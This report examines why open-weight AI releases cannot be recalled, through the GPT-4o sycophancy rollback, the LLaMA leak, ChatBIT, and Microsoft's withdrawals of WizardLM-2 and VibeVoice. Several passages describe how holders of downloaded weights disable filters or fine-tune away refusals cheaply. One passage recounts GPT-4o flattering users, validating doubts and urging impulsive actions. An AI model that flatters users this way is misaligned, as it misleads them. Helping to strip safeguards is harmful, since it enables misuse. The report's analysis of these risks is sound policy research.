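# Open-weight AI models as releases that cannot be rolled back

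## Open weights and what it means to roll back a deployment

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released models this way. If someone finds a flaw after release, the developer can stop distributing the model and publish a better version, but cannot change, disable or retrieve the copies other people already have. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can replace a faulty version for all its users, sometimes within a day.

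The difference matters for AI safety because developers rely a good deal on correcting models after release. They test a model, deploy it, learn what the tests missed and fix it. When the model is a file on other people's machines, how much developers can still correct depends on exactly what they released.

### Weights, copies and derivatives

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, uses a very long calculation to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The weights are the numbers in that calculation. Training on numerous examples sets their values and therefore the model's behaviour, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains in its report on models with widely available weights. The finished weights are an ordinary computer file. The larger of the two models that OpenAI released in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b,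 has about 117 billion weights in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on a cheap external drive.

With a hosted model, that file stays with the provider. Users type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and the provider's servers run the model and return the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes levels of access ranging from models nobody outside the company can use, through apps and APIs, to weights anyone can download and finally models released with their training data and code. People often call any model with downloadable weights "open source", but most of these models come without the training code or data, and some carry restrictive licences. "Open-weight" is the more accurate term for them, and the weights are the part that matters for rollback.

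Developers have reasons to release a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so open weights let people with far less money study and build on one, for instance by adapting it to a minority language. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines and keep its data in-house. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that open weights reduce market concentration and let many outsiders probe a model for faults.

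Someone who has the weights can also change them. The most common way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Without any new data, a holder can also merge several models into one, remove parameters, or store the numbers at lower precision so that the model runs on a smaller machine. A model altered in any of these ways is a derivative. NTIA notes that making one takes much less knowledge and computing power than training from scratch. Each derivative is a new file with its own name and users, and it may keep the original's flaws.

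Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API, but these providers still run the customised model and can switch it off.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. Developers train some of them into the model by showing it requests it should refuse and rewarding it for refusing. Bengio and colleagues describe these safeguards as "baked into the model parameters". Others are separate programs and procedures that the provider puts around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, and account bans.

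When a user asks a hosted chatbot for help making a weapon, an input filter may stop the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse. If the model answers anyway, an output filter may catch the answer, and the provider may notice a pattern of such requests and close the account. A person who runs the same weights at home only has to get past the model's own refusal. The provider's filters run on its own servers, and even if the developer publishes a filter with the weights, the person can leave it off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable to release but trivial for holders to disable.

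Trained-in refusals take more work to remove, because the holder has to alter the weights. Researchers measure attack success rate, the share of test attacks after which a model does what it should have refused to do, and tamper resistance, the effort it takes to undo a safeguard by altering the weights. Tamper resistance has been poor so far. Casper and colleagues find that developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but in tests by other parties the best methods hold for only several hundred training steps. Even a defence that held for thousands of steps might take an attacker minutes and tens of dollars to undo, though the attacker would also need suitable training data, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

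The UK's AI Security Institute considers safeguards on the surrounding system, on access and on maintenance "largely infeasible" once weights are public, and safeguards in the model itself much more difficult. A developer who publishes weights therefore gives up most kinds of safeguard at once, and cannot strengthen those in the model itself in copies already downloaded.

### Deploy, observe, fix, deliver

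Iterative correction means making systems safer by deploying them, observing failures and fixing what turns up. Each round has four steps:

1. The developer deploys the model.
2. Somebody observes a failure.
3. The developer makes a fix.
4. The fix reaches every running copy.

OpenAI went through all four in about five days in April 2025. An update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. At the time, GPT-4o ran in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest account, describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

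OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive user data. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined badly. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as an extra reward, and users sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

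OpenAI began releasing the faulty update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a provider places before every conversation. This change quickly softened the behaviour without altering the weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version first, overnight, and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

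Most of this is OpenAI's account of its own mistake. OpenAI mentions monitoring, internal signals and user feedback, while Casper and colleagues credit external evaluation with identifying the problem. Nobody disputes that the flaw got past the tests, showed up in use, and was gone from the service a few days later. OpenAI concluded that its evaluations will not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot problems, which is also the core of the general argument for iterative correction. The repair worked because every conversation passed through OpenAI's servers and because the company still had the earlier version.

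For downloaded weights, the first step is the same or easier. The second is different because the developer sees no conversations and collects no ratings, so it loses the signals that OpenAI was watching that weekend. But outside researchers can examine the weights directly and run tests that a hosted service would not permit. Bengio and colleagues think this wider scrutiny makes it more likely, though not guaranteed, that somebody will find harmful flaws. Failures are still discovered, but often by people the developer does not know and cannot direct. The third step is still possible, since the developer can train and publish a corrected model just as it would for a hosted service.

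The fourth step fails with open weights because the developer has no way to update the copies. Each holder has to learn that a new version exists, decide to use it, download it and replace the old one. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old version also has to repeat that work on the new one. Nor can the developer make a quick repair through the system prompt, as OpenAI did that Sunday night, because people who run a model themselves write their own. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could take back the GPT-4o update but not its release of gpt-oss-120b, which by their count had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI knew this when it published the model. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that the company can neither add mitigations nor revoke access after release.

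Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs the weights for them, and this is a partial exception because the company can update its service for all its customers at once. A developer's fix can still reach those customers if the company follows the developer's announcements and agrees that the new version is better.

### Patch, rollback, withdrawal, recall, retirement

"Taking a model back" can mean at least five different things, and they have different effects on copies that are already out.

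| Act | What the developer does | Effect on a hosted model | Effect on downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Corrects a particular fault, in the weights or around them | Reaches every user | Reaches holders who install it |
| Rollback | Replaces a faulty version with an earlier or corrected one for every user at once | The old or corrected version takes over | None; a holder may switch versions by choice |
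| Withdrawal | Ends further distribution | Ends use as well, if the provider stops the service | None; existing copies go on working |
| Recall | Tries to get existing copies returned, disabled or taken out of use | The provider can disable the model itself | Depends on finding each holder and on what the holder does |
| Retirement | Ends service for an older model, usually because a successor exists | Users move to the successor | At most, support from the developer ends |

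In the GPT-4o case, the new system prompt was a patch and the return to the previous version was a rollback. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) includes the heading "Open Models Cannot be Rolled Back or Updated". The heading is right about rollbacks but too strong about updates. Developers of open models publish updates and many users install them, but developers cannot make every user do so.

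Article 3 of the EU AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. A recall is any measure that aims to return the system to the provider, or to take it out of service or disable it where deployers already have it. Both definitions depend on the measure's aim, so a recall that brings back few copies is still a recall. When a developer deletes an open-weight model from its download page, that is a withdrawal rather than a recall.

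A company may also retire a model that has no fault. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company had already removed the model when it released GPT-5, but restored it after subscribers who preferred its warmth complained. Some users protested again, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that they were "revolting", partly over the newer model's colder personality, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations moved to successor models by default, and the last business and education customers were to lose GPT-4o in ChatGPT after 3 April, while developers could still use it through the API.

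People who wanted to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT could not, because they never had the weights. If it had been an open-weight model, they could have kept running it for as long as their hardware lasted. That would benefit someone attached to a chatbot's manner, but it would also let someone keep a version with weak refusals.

### How much removal from hosting sites achieves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says flatly that open-weight releases are irreversible and that there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". It adds that developers who build an open-weight model into their products inherit its flaws, including any susceptibility to attacks on its safeguards. The report is a useful reference on irreversibility because more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and its remit was to assess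 evidence rather than recommend policy.

Withdrawing an open-weight model can still limit its misuse. When a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub takes a model down, copies become harder to find, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. It is much less of a barrier to motivated people, who can look for a copy uploaded elsewhere or use one they saved earlier. Copies may also depend little on any one site. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a system designed to evade control by a single party by having users pass files directly to one another.

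Takedown requests may work a little better for large or heavily used models. These are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which NTIA treats as relevant to how well the requests work, presumably because a data centre is an identifiable business that can receive one. But large models don't always need a data centre, since gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor.

If a release is final, the developer can change course only before it. One option is a staged release, in which the developer widens access to the model in steps and observes the results between them, so that it can stop before publishing the weights. Another is to assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds given what people could already do without it. Permanence makes this harder to assess because every published model stays available and becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. Bengio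 and colleagues warn that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each looked acceptable at the time.

### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows why the holders who do not want a fix matter more as time passes. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 1,000,000 copies of a model are in use when somebody finds a flaw, and that the developer publishes a corrected version the same day. Of the holders, 50,000 want the flaw (it might be a weak refusal that they find convenient) and never update. The other 950,000 are willing but slow, and each month 20% of the outdated copies still in their hands are replaced. After *t* months the number of faulty copies is

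50,000 + 950,000 × 0.8^*t*

| Months after the fix | Faulty copies with willing holders | Faulty copies with holders who want the flaw | Total | Share held by those who want the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 6 | about 249,000 | 50,000 | about 299,000 | 17% |
| 12 | about 65,000 | 50,000 | about 115,000 | 43% |
| 24 | about 4,500 | 50,000 | about 54,000 | 92% |

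The update eliminates 88% of the faulty copies in a year and almost 95% in two, but those copies belonged to people who had no use for the flaw. If the danger is deliberate misuse, the update has barely reduced it. If the flaw instead hurts whoever runs the model, such as a bug that gives wrong answers about drug doses, few people would want to keep it and the update would remove most of the harm. A stronger update campaign would only speed up replacement among people willing to update. If they replaced 40% of their outdated copies each month instead of 20%, about 52,000 faulty copies would remain after a year, nearly all of them held by people who want the flaw. For a hosted model, the number of faulty copies falls to zero when the rollback finishes, regardless of what users want.

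The example makes the developer's task look easier than it is, partly because it assumes that somebody knows how many copies exist. In practice, a hosting site can count downloads, but this doesn't give the number of copies, since one person may download a file five times and another may download it once and use it to serve thousands of customers. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking spread and use among the basic problems of managing open-weight models.

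The formula also leaves out copies made from old copies. Suppose that the 50,000 grow by 2% each month as their holders pass the file on. The total would then fall for about 22 months, to some 84,000, and then rise again. The formula does not count derivatives either. A model fine-tuned from the faulty version, or made by merging it with two others, may have the same flaw under a different name, and its users may not know that the correction applies to them.

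## Meta's LLaMA in 2023: a leak, takedown notices and derivatives

In February 2023 Meta tried to restrict the weights of its model LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) to researchers. A week later somebody posted the files on a public message board, and Meta spent the following weeks asking websites to remove them. The leak is an early example of how much a developer can do to withdraw weights once they are public, and of what people build from the copies in the meantime.

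### From a restricted release to a torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It was very capable for its size. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks tested, and the smaller versions were fairly cheap to run.

LLaMA was a foundation model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, so the main safeguard was Meta's control over who received it. Meta promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Those who got it accepted a licence for noncommercial research. On release day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company was "committed to this open model of research" (Fortune,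 2023).

Other companies at the time let outsiders use their newest models only through an app or an API. Meta gave approved researchers the model files, which any recipient could pass on.

On Friday 3 March a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a BitTorrent link to the whole set, and it spread quickly, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes. The same day somebody proposed an edit to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, that would have added the link to the official documentation. A day later another user proposed adding links to copies on Hugging Face.

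Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that the company would not stop its open research practices.

### What the takedown notices reached

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of LLaMA, calling them an unauthorised distribution of its property. Hugging Face complied, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights.

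The larger action came two weeks later and concerned a script called llama-dl. The script contained no weights. It downloaded all four sizes of LLaMA, 219 gigabytes in total, at about 40 megabytes a second, according to SourcePulse's *llama-dl by shawwn*. At that speed the download takes about an hour and a half. The script's author, Shawn Presser, who posts as shawwn, told The Verge that he had downloaded the weights from Facebook, not from 4chan. After Meta shut down the link the script used, he pointed the script at a copy on another server.

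In a copyright notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) named only Presser's repository. But other users had made forks of it, which are copies under their own accounts, and the firm acting for Meta stated that all or most of these infringed in the same way. GitHub's rules allow it to act on such a statement without a separate complaint about each fork if the network has more than 100 repositories. It applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. This took down up to 403 copies of a set of instructions for downloading LLaMA, rather than copies of the model itself.

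| Where people could get LLaMA | What Meta did | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own download link | Shut it down | A copy on another server |
| Repositories on Hugging Face | Asked for their removal, and Hugging Face agreed | Files that visitors had already saved |
| The llama-dl script and its forks | Sent GitHub a notice covering 403 repositories | The weights, and saved copies of the script |
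| The torrent | Had no single operator to write to | Files on the machines of everyone taking part |
| Private computers | Had no list of the holders | All of the files |

Copies of LLaMA survived even though Meta acted quickly and the hosting companies cooperated. A takedown notice works only if it can be sent to someone who will act on it, and Meta had no such recipient for the torrent or for copies on home computers.

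Even on GitHub, Meta could rely on takedown notices alone only while nobody contested them. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that a user who thinks a notice is wrong can send a counter notice, and that the complainant then has to go to court to keep the material down. (The DMCA, or Digital Millennium Copyright Act, is the US law behind these notices.) Such a case might have been awkward for Meta, because copyright protects human expression and it was unclear whether it covered billions of numbers that a computer had calculated from publicly available text.

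### Alpaca: a demo that Stanford could close

In March 2023, while Meta was sending notices, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a derivative of the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA. They used a method called Self-Instruct, in which an existing language model writes many example requests and answers, and developers fine-tune another model on them. The fine-tuning turned LLaMA, which only continued text, into a model that followed instructions about as well as one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, at modest cost.

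Stanford hosted a public demo of Alpaca on a web page but closed it within days, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. For users of the demo, the withdrawal was as complete as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o two years later.

The training data and code stayed public, so anyone who had the smallest LLaMA model could fine-tune it on the same examples and get something very close to Alpaca, without even the demo's inadequate filters. Only approved researchers had Meta's weights before the leak, but afterward anyone who could use BitTorrent could get them. Neither Meta nor Stanford could withdraw both the weights and the training data and code.

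Stanford could have deleted the data and code as well, but that would probably have been no more effective than Meta's takedown notice against llama-dl. A recipe is even harder to suppress than a set of weights because it is small and someone who understands the method can write a new version.

### The senators' questions

Senators Richard Blumenthal, chair of a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak on 6 June 2023. They asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) includes the full letter.

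The senators asked what risk assessment Meta had made before the release, how many researchers it had approved, and how it had planned to stop them from sharing the files. They also asked what Meta had done since to limit the damage, and whether it had tracked where LLaMA went and who used it, including for fraud and spam on Meta's own platforms. They requested records of takedown notices and cease-and-desist letters, and asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API, or a restricted environment on its own machines, instead of the weights.

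That last question was about the choice that mattered most. Many researchers who wanted to measure LLaMA's biases could have done so through an API, which Meta could have closed if something went wrong. Researchers who wanted to study the model's inner workings or retrain it would have lost a lot with only an API, because that work generally requires the weights. The senators partly agreed, writing that access to the full model allows research and testing that closed systems do not readily permit, but that companies can update and control centralised models more effectively, "at least at this stage of technology's development".

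Their evidence of harm from LLaMA was weak. They pointed out that LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do, but a fraudster could easily write one without a language model. They mentioned automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also wrote that Stanford had taken Alpaca down over incorrect information and troubling responses, but it had taken down only the demo. Their better argument was that LLaMA would always be available to people with bad intentions, so the harm seen by June 2023 was a poor guide to the total.

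### ChatBIT and the question of which Llama

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had built a model called ChatBIT on one of Meta's models (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the PLA's Academy of Military Science.

The ChatBIT researchers built on LLaMA-13B, the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's original LLaMA, according to their own paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Pomfret and Pang instead named Llama 2 13B and dated its release to February 2023, but Llama 2 came out in July of that year. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, also connected ChatBIT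 with Llama 2, but described the model from Meta's February 2023 paper.

About 15 months after the leak, a model that Meta had meant for approved, noncommercial researchers was the basis of a Chinese military research project. Neither Reuters nor Cheung explains how the project's researchers got the weights. They might have used one of the many torrents or other copies available by 2024.

Zhang and colleagues wanted a model for open-source intelligence, or intelligence gathered from public material. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online, fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them, and compared the result, ChatBIT, with Vicuna-13B, another derivative of the same model. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on every measure. But the measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer, which is a crude way to judge intelligence work. ChatBIT had also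 been trained on military material, unlike Vicuna, so a small advantage on military questions was to be expected.

Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and doubted that the project had achieved much. She had an interest in saying so, but the published results don't contradict her.

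Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". In a statement printed in Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), Meta added that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI.

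This defence has some merit. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used a mix of foreign and Chinese models for intelligence tools, and that the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. If Meta had erased every copy of LLaMA in mid-2024, Chinese military researchers would probably have lost a few months at most, so LLaMA added little marginal risk by then. But by arguing that the use was unimportant, Meta also in effect admitted that it could not stop it.

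### What a licence can do about copies already out

The licence terms that Reuters quoted prohibit military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses of Meta's models, among others, and require any service with more than 700 million users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Cheung calls the military restrictions "paper tigers". That description fits the PLA, which was never likely to obey an American company's terms or answer to an American court, but it is too sweeping for other users.

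The Llama licence also has a clause that resembles a recall. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, says this could significantly disrupt a business with Llama 3 built into its products. A bank or a large software company would take such a demand seriously because it has a legal department and a reputation and money to lose. Makers of derivatives can face legal threats too. Techyon, summarising a forum post, described a project that removed its altered Llama models from its repositories in 2026 after a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf. If the account is right, the project stopped distributing the models there, but copies already downloaded were not recalled.

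Before the clause can lead to the removal of even one copy, Meta must learn of the breach, find out who is responsible, and have some way to put pressure on them. Meta knew about the ChatBIT breach and who was responsible because the researchers had published a paper under their own names, which most holders who misuse a model will not do. Even then, this knowledge was not enough to get a copy removed.

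People who downloaded LLaMA from the torrent had never accepted Meta's terms. Meta could hardly hold them to a contract, so it relied on copyright in its takedown notices.

A more basic limit on using the clause to correct models is that it applies only when a user has broken the terms. If Meta discovered that a version of Llama gave dangerous answers, it could only ask users who had kept to the terms to delete the model or install a better one, because the breach clause would not let it require them to.

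Licences are much better at giving permission than at restricting use. In November 2024, the same month as the Reuters report, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies use its models, as RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, notes. Announcing the change was enough, because agencies that want to follow the rules only need to know what the rules are. Stricter terms also work only on people who follow the rules, and they are rarely the people a developer is worried about.

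### From the leak to public release

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes. Businesses as well as researchers could now download the weights. The licence allowed many commercial uses and came with an acceptable use policy. Alongside the foundation models, Meta published chat versions that it had fine-tuned using human ratings for helpfulness and safety. Unlike the original LLaMA, the chat versions were trained to refuse some requests, though anyone who disliked the refusals could start from the foundation model.

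Meta kept releasing weights publicly through Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. Other developers' derivatives include altered versions of Llama 3.3 and the Llama-based versions of DeepSeek's R1. Meta has since moved on to a model family called Muse, although the *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page on its developer site still listed Llama 3 and 4 in August 2026.

The evidence that the leak pushed Meta into releasing Llama 2 is weak. Zuckerberg had praised open research on the day LLaMA came out, and the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success. The leak may have made the decision easier by showing how much outside developers would do with the weights. Llama 2's release also makes it harder to judge the takedowns. From July, anyone who wanted a Meta model could legally get a newer one, so there was much less reason to look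 for LLaMA, and nobody can tell how scarce the notices would have made it if Meta had kept its later models private.

The leak says most about restricted access to weights as a stage in a staged release. If each approved person has a probability *p* of passing the files on, and *n* people have them, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

assuming that they act independently. Suppose that *p* is one in a thousand, which would be a trustworthy group. With 1,000 recipients the chance of a leak is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Vetting lowers *p*, but a group large enough to be useful for research is also large enough to be risky, and one leak is as good as a public release. A developer that wants a stage from which it can still turn back should keep the weights on its own servers during that stage.

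LLaMA is weaker evidence about models that developers publish on purpose. Meta never meant the public to have the weights, and it sent the takedown notices to regain control over access, not to correct a fault in the model. A developer that publishes openly can at least prepare by testing for misuse and training the model to refuse harmful requests before release. But it may find takedowns harder than Meta did, because it will have given people permission to make copies.

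## Two models Microsoft withdrew: WizardLM-2 in 2024 and VibeVoice in 2025

Microsoft has twice published a model's weights on purpose and then tried to take them back. In April 2024 it withdrew WizardLM-2, a family of language models, within hours because its researchers had skipped a required test. In September 2025 it withdrew much of VibeVoice, a speech generator, eleven days after release because people were misusing it. Both came with licences that let anyone copy and share them, so Microsoft had much weaker grounds for takedown notices than Meta had with LLaMA.

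### A release without its toxicity test

China-based researchers at Microsoft Research Asia made WizardLM-2 by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral models on data generated by other AI models. They announced it in three sizes on 15 April 2024. The largest, WizardLM-2 8x22B, has 141 billion weights and is derived from Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral AI had released the week before. In the team's own comparison, it came just behind a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The original model card, preserved by a user called alpindale in *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which grants anyone irrevocable permission to copy, alter and redistribute the files.

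Microsoft took the models off GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later. About 20 minutes after that, someone on Hugging Face asked whether the weights would come back. The team's account, WizardLM, apologised and explained that it had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process". The item was toxicity testing, which measures how often a model produces insulting, obscene or threatening text. The team had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process. It promised to finish the test and re-release the model as soon as possible.

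The test seems to have been part of a larger approval step. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a report in The Information, which cites an employee familiar with the process. According to the employee, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every AI model before publication, and tests whether it can do harmful things such as create violent or disturbing content. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), Microsoft told the British government that it ran a board of that name jointly with OpenAI, and that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4. As Microsoft described it, a review starts when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. It is unclear whether a fine-tuned version of a public model would have crossed that threshold. Either way, the board could only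 help if researchers went to it first, and the WizardLM team published without its approval.

The withdrawal also affected models that nobody had complained about. On 16 April Hugging Face told users that the author had made all WizardLM models and datasets private, including older ones. Together the models had been getting over 100,000 downloads a month, and some demos that relied on them would fail. Users who had relied on the official page and kept no copy lost the most.

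### Copies and an outside test

Several people downloaded WizardLM-2 in the few hours it was available and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) adds that even the WizardLM channel on Discord appeared to link to a list of copies.

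The withdrawal may have increased demand for WizardLM-2. OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for customers, had started hosting the model almost as soon as it was released. OctoAI describes a surge of interest after the takedown, with Reddit users clamouring for a model they presumed was toxic.

They were probably wrong about that. OctoAI and Vijil, a company that tests AI systems, ran 9,900 prompts through a copy of WizardLM-2 8x22B and published the results the same week. They took some prompts from a standard collection, generated others with a model built to provoke bad answers, and had specialists write the rest. Another model judged whether each response was toxic. They ran the same prompts on Mixtral 8x22B, the model the WizardLM team started from, and on Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older Mistral model trained to follow instructions. The table gives the share of responses that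 passed.

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Mixtral 8x22B | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1,000 | 75.6% | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| Profanity | 1,000 | 79.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Severe toxicity | 1,000 | 79.8% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Attacks on identity | 1,000 | 86.8% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adversarial attacks | 50 | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Average of all nine types | 9,900 | 89.5% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

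The last figure in the table is a correction. OctoAI printed an overall score of 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which made WizardLM-2 look clearly better, but the nine scores it gave for that model average 98.5. WizardLM-2 behaved about as well as Mistral's own instruction-following model and much better than Mixtral 8x22B, the model it was based on. Based on the scores for each type of prompt, about 110 of WizardLM-2's 9,900 responses failed, compared with about 950 for Mixtral 8x22B.

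OctoAI was offering the model to developers, so it had an interest in a good result, and Vijil sells such tests. The test is also weak evidence about deliberate misuse. A toxicity detector would probably pass a polite explanation of how to commit a crime. Only 50 of the prompts were adversarial attacks, and WizardLM-2 failed two of them while the other models failed none. There is also no sign that Microsoft's own test used the same prompts or passing standard.

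Still, the result suggests that publishing WizardLM-2 added little risk of toxic text. Anyone who wanted such text could download Mixtral 8x22B, which produced more of it and was still available. Mistral AI also released an official instruction-following version of Mixtral 8x22B that week, which gave people who wanted a capable assistant another choice.

OctoAI's response also shows that hosting companies may not help to withdraw a model. OctoAI knew why Microsoft had withdrawn WizardLM-2 and could have switched it off for all its customers at once. But it had permission to use the weights, so it could decide for itself. It arranged a test, was satisfied with the result and kept offering the model.

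### The re-release that did not come

As far as public sources show, Microsoft has not published the results of its toxicity test or re-released WizardLM-2. About three months after the apology, the team announced a paper on how it had produced the training data for WizardLM-2, but no new weights. Around the end of 2024, a second Hugging Face account, WizardLM Team, offered ten older models from the group but no version of WizardLM-2. The original WizardLM account was still active in June 2026 but listed no public models.

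The public evidence is consistent with the model having failed the test, or having passed and then been set aside for other priorities. Anyone using a copy therefore has OctoAI's figures but none from the developer, although such a test takes days at most.

Copies are still easy to find. In late July 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal, alpindale's re-upload was still on Hugging Face and had been downloaded 9,808 times in the previous month. That is far fewer than the millions of downloads a popular current model gets, but a lot for a model that its developer offered for a few hours.

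After a model is withdrawn, users cannot easily confirm that a copy is genuine. Eleven days after the release, ethanc8 (2024) listed copies of the group's models in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, with a warning that ethanc8 had not checked them against the originals. Somebody could have altered a copy before uploading it, by accident or on purpose. A careful user can compare files with the official ones while the developer's page is up, but a withdrawal prevents even users who meant no harm from doing so.

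### VibeVoice and its safeguards

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. The model turns a written script into a spoken conversation, such as a podcast, lasting up to 90 minutes with up to four speakers. The user supplies the script and a recording of each voice to imitate, called a voice prompt. An encoder converts each recording into a compact set of numbers. A language model from Alibaba's Qwen family processes the dialogue and predicts what comes next, another component adds the acoustic detail, and a decoder turns the result into sound.

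The compression is what makes long recordings possible. VibeVoice represents speech in only 7.5 steps a second, so 90 minutes takes

90 × 60 × 7.5 = 40,500 steps

which fits within the roughly 65,000 that the smaller version can handle at once. The *VibeVoice Technical Report* puts the improvement in compression over Encodec, a popular earlier method, at 80 times. There were two versions: VibeVoice-1.5B, and a larger and more stable one, VibeVoice-Large, which could generate about 45 minutes.

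VibeVoice's voice prompt can be a recording of anyone, so cloning a voice without permission works the same way as ordinary use. Microsoft knew this, and its model card, a copy of which Jinstudio has kept online in *VibeVoice-1.5B*, limits the model to research and prohibits cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, for purposes including ransom, satire and getting past voice authentication. The card also prohibits disinformation and live deepfakes on telephone or video calls. But VibeVoice had none of the refusal training that chatbots get. Microsoft's documentation describes it as a pretrained model "without any post-training".

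Instead, Microsoft marked the output. According to the model card, every audio file automatically included a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", and an inaudible watermark that can show where a recording came from. The Decoder presented both as built-in safeguards when it covered the release.

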